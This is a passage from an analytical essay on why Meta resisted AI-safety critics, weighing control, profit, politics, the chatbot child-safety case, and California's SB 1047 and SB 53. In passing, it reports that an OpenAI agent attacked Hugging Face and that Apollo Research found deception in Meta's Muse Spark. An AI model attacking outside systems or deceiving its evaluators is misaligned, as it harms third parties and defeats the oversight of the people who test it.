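If control explains Meta's resistance, shareholder pressure should fail, and it did in May 2026, when all ten proposals from outside investors lost. The board had opposed all of them. Two were about AI, and none was about catastrophic risk. One of the AI proposals asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to build and run AI. The other asked for a data protection assessment of Meta's chatbots. Based on the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the first won about 10% and the second under 7%.

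However, both AI proposals would have lost without Zuckerberg too. The newsletter writer corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated the results on the assumption that he had voted all his shares against:

| Proposal | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Child safety in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
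| End the ten-vote shares | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Meta's other investors clearly wanted more power over Zuckerberg, but most of them didn't want to use it on AI. A 2025 proposal on antisemitism and online hate did better, winning more than 46% of the votes that weren't Zuckerberg's, according to its supporters' calculation in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). That was still short of a majority, and a proposal on the same subject got only 21.3% on corpgov's measure the following year.

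Zuckerberg's voting control explains why internal arguments ended when he made up his mind, as in 2023, when he sided with LeCun over the company's lawyers. It doesn't explain why he chose as he did, since a chief executive with the same control could have kept every model closed.

### The commercial case for free models

Meta took in $201 billion in 2025 and made an operating profit of $83 billion. It told shareholders in its proxy statement that "our business model is ads". OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a good free model hurts them much more than it hurts Meta.

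Suppose a start-up pays a developer of closed models $100,000 a year to run a customer-service chatbot. If Llama does the job nearly as well for $30,000 in computing costs, the developer has to cut its price or lose the customer. Either way, it has less money to spend on products that might draw people away from Instagram. Meta doesn't lose a sale, because in 2023 it wasn't selling a model.

Meta had other reasons to give Llama away. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at the company, told GZERO Media that open release "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta", because outsiders find ways to make the model better and more efficient. Openness also appealed to academics, who are used to publishing their work. But any company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, a rule that could deter large competitors like Google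 or TikTok.

If this explanation is right, Meta should be most open when it earns nothing from selling models, and less open once it has a model to sell. Its releases roughly fit that pattern. The company gave away its best models in 2023 and 2024, kept Muse Spark closed after spending heavily on its new AI division, and then opened an older version once it had stronger ones to offer. Fear of misuse would explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but it fits less well with the release of a more capable successor's weights in October.

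Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising but kept its leading models closed, so an advertising business doesn't make openness inevitable. Google, however, had a cloud business through which to sell its models. Commercial interest can explain almost any decision after the fact, so the timing is better evidence than the existence of a motive.

The motive is also evident in Zuckerberg's politics. Newton noted in Platformer that the policy proposals in the August 2026 essay closely suited Meta's business. Zuckerberg wanted faster approval for data centres, continued controls on chip exports, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the output of another). Newton added that any technology executive would do the same in such an essay. An argument that serves the person making it can still be right, whether it comes from Zuckerberg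 or from his critics at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What Meta's leaders believed

LeCun's beliefs can't have come from Meta's Llama strategy, because he made the same case in 2019, before the company had a language model to give away, and kept making it after he left.

Zuckerberg's doubts go back even further, and they were part of the reason his company missed the chance to buy DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Transformer quoted, DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg felt that he "didn't share their ethical concerns" about AI. Transformer also repeated a report that, when recruiting researchers, he talked about how a self-improving AI would become very good at recommending Reels, Instagram's short videos. If that is accurate, he was imagining a much better product from a technology that his critics saw as a new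 kind of danger. Max Kesin, who works on machine learning at Meta, told Transformer that Zuckerberg was "more interesting/thoughtful internally".

Disbelief in catastrophic AI risk explains Meta's resistance well in the early years, when the critics' demands looked like a large sacrifice to prevent a danger that the company didn't think was real. It explains Meta's position in 2026 less well. By then Zuckerberg thought superintelligence was close and discussed AI systems that might gain too much power, yet he drew much the same conclusion as before.

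Believing in the danger doesn't reliably make a company cautious either. In 2015 Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then helped found OpenAI and spent a decade building towards it. If Zuckerberg had shared that fear, Meta might have tested its models earlier and written a better safety policy, but it might not have moved any more slowly.

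### A reputation for openness

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that they would be careful, so critics can hold them to that promise. Meta also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies in July 2023 in promising the White House that they would test models before release for dangers such as biological and cyber risks, and it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But Meta was better known for releasing models openly than for being careful, so withholding a model could embarrass it more than releasing one.

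If this matters, companies should respond more readily to criticism that shows them breaking their word, and there is some support for this. In August 2026 OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in its own safety framework, and it paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet its new security requirements, Platformer reported. Meta likewise published a framework in time for the Paris summit because it had said it would.

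The evidence is thin, though. OpenAI had just discovered that one of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was reason enough to tighten security with or without a promise. Meta had no recent finding as alarming as Astra's, so its own restraint went untested. Reputation probably made it easier for Meta to dismiss an F on a safety scorecard, but nobody has shown that it was the deciding factor in any important choice.

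### Allies and political money

Academics, start-ups that built on Llama and some digital rights groups joined Meta in defending open weights, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department advised against restricting them. This support made it hard for critics to present Meta as a rogue company. Academics were divided, however. When Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that he hoped to build human-level AI and open-source it, Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who advises the United Nations on AI, called the suggestion "so irresponsible".

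These allies supported openness more than they supported Meta, and they had no evident influence when the company made Muse Spark a closed model. They helped Meta most by making governments reluctant to intervene. Meta later spent money to try to increase that reluctance.

In September 2025 Meta unveiled the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates). Brian Baker, a Republican strategist whom Zuckerberg had hired before the 2024 election to improve his relations with the party, led it, and a Democratic consulting firm helped run it, according to Quartz (2025). Meta later added Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. It also had a group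 in California, for a total of four.

The $65 million was Meta's largest election investment. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Meta Begins $65 Million Push to Advance AI Agenda* (2026), attributed it to the company's fear of state laws that might hold back AI. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that Meta then received refunds of $25 million in July and August 2026, leaving $40 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them.

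Marc Andreessen, a Meta director since 2008, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a larger network that is separate from Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

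By the autumn, AI money had become something of a liability. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and quoted observers who put this down to public anger about data centres and jobs.

Meta evidently thinks state laws could constrain it, since it put $65 million into state elections. It never spent anything comparable on answering its critics' arguments. The political spending can't explain why Meta published Llama in 2023 and 2024, because the company had not yet begun spending on this scale. The spending also didn't stop California from enacting SB 53 in the same month that the American Technology Excellence Project appeared.

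Zuckerberg has been much more willing to make voluntary promises. In September 2026, the same month he rejected a coordinated slowdown, he joined other executives in signing President Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", set out safeguards and asked companies to police themselves.

### Did Meta employ too few worried people?

Meta may have changed little because few of its staff shared the critics' concerns. Meta employees made up only about 5% of the first-day signatories to the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, while almost half worked at Anthropic. These shares are a rough measure of concern, because nobody has published how many people at each company could have signed. Signing was also easier at Anthropic and OpenAI, which endorsed the petition, than at Meta, where it meant publicly taking a position the chief executive didn't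 share.

Staffing does not seem to have been the main obstacle. After Alexandr Wang took over and people such as Dawn Song and Summer Yue held senior posts, Meta's safety policy started to cover loss of control. But Wang's division went back to publishing the weights of large models, and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown seven weeks after Song, Yue and his chief scientist had signed the petition. The new people seem to have influenced Meta's safety testing more than its decisions.

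Court documents about AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character, show more clearly what happens when Meta's staff object. The documents come from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't consider it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic companions whose characters were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

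In March 2024 another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that Torrez had cherry-picked the documents, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The documents contain nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, and some describe him as wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger teenagers. He also scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring, according to two people whose account Common Dreams repeated from Reuters.

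Senior staff at Meta were therefore worried about a subject where hardly anyone disputed that harm was possible, and they still lost at least one important argument. A few more researchers worried about extinction would probably not have done better.

### What happened with chatbots and children

The same chatbots are the best comparison for the dispute over catastrophic risk, because on this subject Meta did eventually change.

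In early August 2025, Reuters asked Meta about an internal rulebook that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook, which was more than 200 pages long. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play before the story appeared on 14 August, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). It did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned.

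Meta kept those rules despite earlier warnings, until a reporter obtained the text. Senator Edward Markey reminded Zuckerberg in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that he had written to him about chatbots in September 2023. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers, and ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group, issued a public warning.

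The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, ordered Meta to preserve its records for an investigation. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reported that Brazilian authorities gave the company 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with child-like personas, and that Texas opened an investigation three days later. On 25 August, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, as the Tennessee Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). On 28 August, the nonprofit Common Sense Media (2025) advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI.

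On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide and self-harm with them, and would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some characters, according to Reuters (2025). In October it announced that parents would be able to switch off chats with AI characters (Fortune, 2025), a control close to the one Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected in 2024. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether until it had a new version with parental controls, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions*.

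Zuckerberg had the same voting power throughout, so it didn't prevent Meta from changing. Shareholder pressure doesn't explain the changes Meta made. Even excluding his votes, the 2026 child-safety proposal won only about a third as much support as the one on AI data.

#### Victims, prosecutors and documents

In the child-safety case, identifiable children were already in danger, and critics could quote sentences Reuters had found in Meta's own rulebook that no company wanted to defend. The critics of Llama, by contrast, had a forecast and an experiment with no control group, and Meta had respectable scientists on its side.

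Parents could sue over harm to children, and prosecutors could use existing law. Torrez sued under a 1970 consumer protection law, and his case made the Meta staff's objections public. In August 2026 a judge ordered limits on how Meta's chatbots can interact with children, and the two phases of the case left the company owing $942 million, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). No one has died in a pandemic that Llama helped cause, so no family can sue over one and use the case to obtain what Meta's staff wrote about the risk.

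At its 2025 rate of operating profit, Meta earns $942 million in about four days, and its share price barely moved. But other cases could cost far more. Four states were seeking $1.4 trillion that August. In October a separate New Mexico case over Facebook privacy ended with a $25 billion penalty (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026), which is more than three months of operating profit. The maximum fine for one violation under SB 53 is $1 million, which Meta earns in about six minutes.

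#### The price of giving way

The two sets of critics also asked for different things. Stopping a chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old costs Meta very little, but keeping model weights private or slowing development could drive away developers and recruits and put the company behind its competitors. Meta has also fought harder against child-safety demands that are expensive to meet. It said it would appeal against the New Mexico ruling, which requires it to make its apps less addictive and cap the hours that people under 17 spend on them.

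It is hard to tell from one comparison which difference mattered most. The order of events helps a little. Meta removed the worst passages before any of the prosecutors had reacted to the story, so their reaction can't have been the immediate cause. But lawsuits over children's safety were already under way and must have made the rulebook look dangerous to keep. Meta's quick withdrawal of the Muse Image feature in July 2026 followed the same pattern. In both cases people could see who was affected and Meta could fix the problem easily, neither of which was true of catastrophic risk.

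### The critics' own weaknesses

Some of the critics were abrasive, but tone was probably not the main problem, because the child-safety campaign was harsh too and did not do badly. The attorneys general told the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*), and Hawley's letter was no gentler. Politeness doesn't seem to have helped Meta's AI safety critics much either, since the company never publicly answered Stein-Perlman's sober website.

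The critics' reliance on forecasts was a bigger handicap. To accept their case against Llama in 2023, a Meta executive had to believe that later models would be much more dangerous and that the company wouldn't stop in time. An executive who doubted either could wait and see without hurting Meta. The forecast has since held up fairly well.

The critics also disagreed about open weights, so Meta couldn't have satisfied all of them. Nearly all of them wanted better testing before release, but Meta was slow to provide even that. There is no sign that their disagreements influenced Meta, but they must have made the critics easier to ignore. By contrast, no child-safety group defended the chatbot rulebook.

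### Ranking the explanations

On the public evidence, the explanations rank as follows, starting with the best supported:

1. **Money.** It fits both the openness of 2023 and 2024 and the more selective releases of 2026, and it explains why Meta conceded cheap things sooner than expensive ones.
2. **No victims and no serious penalty.** The child-safety case supports this well, but it is a single comparison in which several things differed at once.
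3. **Zuckerberg's control.** The votes are a matter of record, but they explain how he could refuse and not why he did.
4. **Belief.** LeCun and Zuckerberg held their views before Meta had a commercial reason to, but Zuckerberg later accepted more of the danger without changing course much.
5. **The critics' case.** Relying on forecasts clearly hurt them. Their disagreements may have, and their tone probably mattered little.
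6. **Allies and political spending.** Allies made regulation of open weights less likely, but the money came too late to explain the early releases and achieved little that anyone can point to.
7. **Reputation.** This is plausible, but almost nothing tests it.
8. **Staff.** Meta had senior people who objected to the chatbots and others who signed the petition, and Zuckerberg went his own way both times.

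## Would the effort have done more good elsewhere?

The effort would probably have done more good elsewhere, though not much more, because critics spent so little of it on Meta. Legislation looks like the best alternative. SB 53, which covers every large developer, seems to have done more to change Meta's safety policy than anything aimed at Meta alone. But ignoring Meta would have been a mistake, because it caught up with the leading developers in 2026 after a period when it was easy to dismiss.

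### How much effort went into Meta

By August 2026, writers on LessWrong had tagged 264 posts "OpenAI", 145 "Anthropic" and 92 "DeepMind". LessWrong had no tag for Meta's AI work. The closest tag, for open-source AI, was on 43 of the site's roughly 20,000 posts about AI. Tags are a crude measure, since posts about LeCun or Llama may carry other tags and posts about Anthropic may praise the company. Still, the counts suggest that Meta was a minor interest on the site.

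Protesters also went elsewhere. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, lists 15 protests between May 2023 and February 2024. Only one, Holly Elmore's, was at a Meta office, and two were at OpenAI's. In March 2026 nearly 200 people marched through San Francisco on a route that went from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI but didn't include Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

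Nobody has added up the hours, but a rough guess is ten person-years: two for the scorecards' work on Meta, two for research on Llama such as the 2023 hackathon, two for forum posts and debates, one for protests and press work, and three for any work that never became public. At $200,000 per person-year, that comes to $2 million. If the AI safety community averaged only 300 full-time workers over the seven years of the dispute, criticising Meta would have taken up about half a percent of their time. By comparison, AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025 alone, with Meta among the large spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

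So even if critics wasted all those hours, spending them elsewhere would have added only slightly to the community's other work. The question matters more for people deciding what to do next, and it also matters because criticism can have downsides besides the time it takes.

### The case for moving on

Some potential participants in the 2023 protest thought it had the wrong target. In a comment on Elmore's (2023) notice, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, a user called Prometheus wrote that three of the four major AI companies were trying to build godlike AI as fast as they could, while Meta, the fourth, dismissed the danger but lagged behind. Prometheus suspected that effective altruists singled Meta out because the other three companies had recruited so many of them.

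Elmore has since argued for criticising every developer, above all the one with the best reputation. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she writes that many people won't oppose the AI industry while they believe one company in it is good, so Anthropic's reputation protects the others. She doesn't think Meta is harmless, and noted that others were already attacking it over its chatbots. If she is right about how the public thinks, criticism of Anthropic can change opinions of the whole industry, while criticism of Meta mostly confirms what people already believe about it.

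Critics may also have targeted Meta because it was convenient. The blogger ratorthodox claims in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* that writers who work on AI risk have strong incentives not to criticise the leading developers in public, especially Anthropic. Fewer of these writers' friends worked at Meta. However, financial ties may have discouraged criticism of Meta. Linch, a grantmaker who planned to attend the protest, pointed out that some of the money behind most effective altruists' work, including Linch's, probably came indirectly from Meta. One of the movement's largest donors co-founded Facebook.

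Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about the critics' credibility in a reply to Elmore that got more votes than her notice did. He expected the Llama models released by then to do more good than harm, and thought that calling them "fundamentally unsafe" made the community look alarmist. He feared that in five or ten years, earlier false alarms would count against every proposal for reducing existential risk. Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, replied that the public hears only that a company's AI work is bad, and that precision matters later, when campaigners talk to legislators. Johnston may be right about passers-by, but Meta's engineers knew what Llama could do and would have noticed the exaggeration.

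Meta's critics could have put their effort into several other things, such as pressing companies that have promised to be careful, since critics can quote those promises back to them. But even Anthropic resists when it disagrees. In the summer of 2026 it disputed how serious a security flaw was after the White House raised it, and the resulting export controls forced two of its models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A government could force a company to act within days, which a scorecard couldn't do in years, and that is a reason to work on laws instead.

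Meta has also been more receptive to technical work than to argument. It cooperated when Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for deception, and it published the uncomfortable results. Meta hired Dawn Song as a vice-president despite her tests of AI hacking.

Recruiting is harder to combine with public criticism. Linch expected to lose less than most people in similar positions by joining the protest, because Linch was already less likely to get a job at an AI company or in US government policy. Someone who hopes to influence Meta from inside has more to lose and might reasonably decide not to join.

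### The weakest link

In October 2026, after Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown, Emily Forlini of Fortune argued that a slowdown by every other company would fail without Meta, because Meta would overtake them and they would have to speed up again. She quoted an X user who wrote, "One defection breaks the entire strategy because everyone else has to accelerate". Her article gives a small example of this pressure from September, when Meta's Muse assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store and OpenAI quickly responded with a rival.

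Economists have modelled races like this one. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), several players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology they will then use to compete. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less powerful. In every pure-strategy equilibrium (a stable outcome in which each player settles on one choice), all the players choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. Intuitively, a careful player who accepts tighter limits than its rivals falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster they might cause.

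*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a related result by looking at the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. In this model, an extra competitor at the frontier adds risk even if it is no more careless than the others.

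These are simplified models, not measurements, but they explain why Meta could matter more than its own share of the danger suggests. They don't show that criticism would change its behaviour. They also imply that improving Meta alone wouldn't remove the danger, because Z.ai and Moonshot would still publish powerful open models and xAI has a weaker safety record than Meta on most scorecards. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* considers remedies that affect the whole industry, such as mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments.

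In 2023, Meta's critics had a more specific reason for choosing it. Elmore said in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) that Meta, unlike the other top developers, planned to keep releasing its model weights. People who disagreed about much else united against this practice. Matthew Barnett was vaguely against trying to stop AI development at the time, but he intended to join the protest because he thought a single bioterrorist attack would probably outweigh everything Meta's open models had achieved. The release of weights was a good reason to choose Meta while it led in open models, but that reason weakened as Chinese developers caught up.

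### What silence would have meant

Staff and supporters of other AI developers had long used Meta to excuse those developers' speed. In *By how much should Meta's BlenderBot being really bad cause*, a 2022 post about an early Meta chatbot, the writer described asking friends in effective altruism why they were so friendly with OpenAI and DeepMind, which were building the technology they feared. The friends answered that less careful groups weren't far behind, and often named Meta among them.

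If nobody had objected to Meta's conduct, other companies could have treated it as normal and lowered their own standards to match. Barnett wanted to challenge the idea that making the original weights safe is enough to make a model safe. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) makes a broader case for naming companies, warning that shared responsibility for AI safety must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers. However, by making Meta look worse, criticism can also make it easier for a rival to say that the world is safer if the rival wins.

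Elmore wasn't relying on Zuckerberg to change his mind, either. She timed the protest for a Friday afternoon so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. A user called chinscratch guessed that people who dismissed the risk were more likely to join Meta and then reassured one another internally. In this view, the best result would be for a few employees to start speaking up for safety. But protests can miss the employees they are meant to reach. When protesters came to a firm where Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's machine design, used to work, managers suggested that staff leave by a side door, and Byrnes did.

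Meta employees signed the July 2026 petition, so the critics had an audience inside the company. Most of the signers were probably sympathetic before Meta hired them, but they can use good arguments and evidence in meetings that outsiders never hear about.

Journalists were easier to reach. In the discussion of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, the organiser wrote that even a dozen protesters would be a success if they learned from the event and got media attention, since PauseAI had been covered in Wired and the Guardian with fewer than ten. Senators had also written to Zuckerberg about the Llama leak and the 2026 hacking incident. Critics who track Meta's models and policies can help journalists and lawmakers ask better questions, even if Meta never replies to the critics.

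### A calculation with invented numbers

The arguments are easier to compare with some arithmetic. Suppose a critic has one month to spend on either Meta or a developer that tends to respond to criticism. The value of the month is the chance that it changes the company, times the cut in the company's risk if it does, times the company's share of the total risk from AI. All the numbers here are invented:

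| Target | Chance of changing it | Cut in its risk | Share of total risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive developer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0015 |
| Meta | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

Meta has more room to improve, so a change there cuts its risk by a fifth, compared with a twentieth at the responsive developer. But the responsive developer is ten times as likely to change and accounts for twice as much of the danger, so the month of effort does five times as much good there.

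Meta becomes the better target if the chance of changing it is more than 5%, because at 5% the product, 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.15, equals the alternative's 0.0015. The record since 2019 gives little reason to think that a month of one critic's work would have that high a chance. The only change that certainly depended on the critics was Meta's decision to answer a survey.

Criticism of Meta could also do more good if it helps to pass a law. If the law would cut the total risk by a tenth, each percentage point that the critic adds to its chance of passing is worth 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. Criticising Meta is behind by 0.0012, so it becomes the better choice if it adds more than 1.2 percentage points to the law's chances. That assumes criticising the other developer adds nothing. If the law covers every developer, criticising the other one might add just as much, and then the law is no reason to choose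 Meta as the target.

The formula treats each company's risk as separate, which is wrong if the weakest-link argument holds. If the responsive developer would give up half of its improvement to keep pace with Meta, a month spent on that developer is worth only 0.00075, and a month spent on Meta does more good once its chance of success exceeds 2.5%, rather than 5%. But if two-thirds of Meta's share of the risk came from misuse that attackers would otherwise carry out with a Chinese model, the share that Meta could remove would be 0.05, and a month spent on Meta would be worth 0.0001.

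Effort also has diminishing returns, so the 265th post about OpenAI probably achieves less than the first careful post on a Meta policy that nobody else has read. And a forum writer who stops criticising Meta doesn't immediately become a lobbyist or a machine-learning researcher. Finally, the formula leaves out harms such as the loss of credibility that worried Ngo, which could give a month of careless criticism a negative value.

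The result rests on too many guesses to settle the argument, but it shows where the two sides disagree. People who want to keep the focus on Meta have to believe that its restraint affects other companies, or that criticising it reaches lawmakers in a way that criticising its rivals doesn't. California offers a partial test of the second belief.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. The state senate passed it 32–1 in May, and a fierce lobbying fight followed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated how toxic the division was between AI safety experts and some leading venture capitalists.

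Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter in which Rob Sherman, one of its policy executives, complained that the bill would require companies "to meet standards that don't exist", because the safety tests had no agreed benchmarks, and that it put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, this was the first time the company had publicly attacked a state-level attempt to regulate AI. Wiener replied that the bill didn't cover start-ups or ban open-sourcing.

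Sherman was right that the tests were immature, and Meta said much the same in its own framework the following February. But Meta needed some kind of test to keep its Seoul promise. Both men had a point about open models. The bill didn't prohibit them, but a developer that can be sued over a catastrophe has more to fear from a model it can't recall, and Llama's critics wanted developers to feel that pressure.

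Google took a stronger position against the bill than Meta did. Meta registered "Concerns" with the legislature, while Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", according to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which counts both as opponents. Meta also had support from the AI Alliance, a group it had launched with IBM and more than 50 other members, which argued for a veto. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

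Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the liability bill in September 2024 because he thought it was too broad to be effective. Its supporters had got it through the legislature despite opposition from most of the industry, which was more than any protest had achieved, but no company had to change anything.

There is no sign that criticism of Meta helped safety bills such as SB 1047, and it may have hurt them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked SB 1047 as a bill that would "stifle open-source AI", and this accusation may have been easier to believe after safety campaigners had spent a year telling Meta to stop releasing weights. That is speculation, and the firm would surely have opposed the bill anyway. But critics of open models should consider the risk, because researchers and start-ups who liked Llama might have accepted a safety law that didn't seem to threaten it.

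### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the most powerful AI models, and Wiener used their recommendations to write a milder bill, SB 53. Wiener has called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety policies and protects employees who report dangers. The state senate passed an earlier version 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September 2025. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a way to build public trust while AI companies continued to innovate.

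Accounts of what Meta did about SB 53 differ. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. The United States Studies Centre describes both as softly supportive, and Stein-Perlman quotes Meta calling the bill a step in the right direction despite "areas for improvement". Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Meta made that remark after the legislature had passed the bill. ArcaMax reports that while the bill was on Newsom's desk, a Meta spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters whether the company opposed it and complained that many state bills would stifle innovation. GovTech may also have been referring to the money Meta had just put into state elections.

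Meta gave up little by taking a mild public position. SB 53 was a compromise with the industry, as KQED indicated in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta also supported a federal law to override state rules on AI, so it could praise SB 53 while backing a measure that might cancel it.

The critics still got some of what they wanted. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 turned safety promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into legal duties, to create a level playing field. A law is the sensible response to a weakest link because it sets a minimum for everyone without anyone having to persuade Zuckerberg. Within seven months of the signing, Meta had replaced its framework with one that covered loss of control, and had promised to publish safety reports. The law isn't the only possible reason, but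 it explains the change better than the protest or the scorecards do.

It is less clear how much this reduces the danger. Stein-Perlman, who had spent more than a year grading these companies, thought SB 53 was too weak to make much difference, though he deferred to experts he trusted who were more optimistic. If a law cuts total risk by 1% instead of 10%, the critic in the invented example has to add 12 percentage points to its chances, instead of 1.2, before Meta becomes the better target, and one person's month of criticism is very unlikely to do that.

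Criticism of Meta may have helped SB 53 indirectly. Rules that apply to every company appeal most to one that already takes precautions and thinks a rival doesn't. Anthropic, which came first in several safety rankings, supported the bill. The scorecards made the differences between companies visible, and Meta was near the bottom of most of them. But so were xAI and others, and nobody involved in passing SB 53 seems to have credited the campaign against Meta. The work on SB 53, which didn't single out any company, appears to have changed Meta more than that campaign did.

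### Would it have been wise to ignore Meta?

In early 2026, it seemed that safety campaigners could ignore Meta. Its Llama models had fallen behind, and it had released no new leading model for months. The people who marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that March followed the same reasoning as Prometheus in 2023.

The following month Meta released Muse Spark, and by October Zuckerberg said the company had reached the frontier. Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, according to Forlini. Bill Nguyen, a veteran Silicon Valley entrepreneur, said that Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought". A critic who looked at Meta's investment as well as its latest model could have foreseen some of this. Zuckerberg had been hiring researchers and building data centres since 2025, and planned to spend $145 billion on computing capacity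 and other capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as the year before.

Meta's return made the company more important to influence, but no easier. More protests outside its offices in 2025 wouldn't have stopped Zuckerberg from buying chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Meta's share of the total risk rose from 0.05 in March to 0.15 in October. The value of changing the company would have tripled, but the chance of changing it may even have fallen, because success had given Zuckerberg less reason to listen.

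However, critics could have kept up with Meta by assigning perhaps one or two people full time to read every safety report and policy change, stay in touch with worried employees, and explain to reporters and legislators what had changed. Most of the remaining effort could have gone to laws that bind all developers. The monitoring would also have prepared the marchers to deal with Meta. They wanted the leading companies to pause together, and by October Meta was one of the companies whose agreement they needed.
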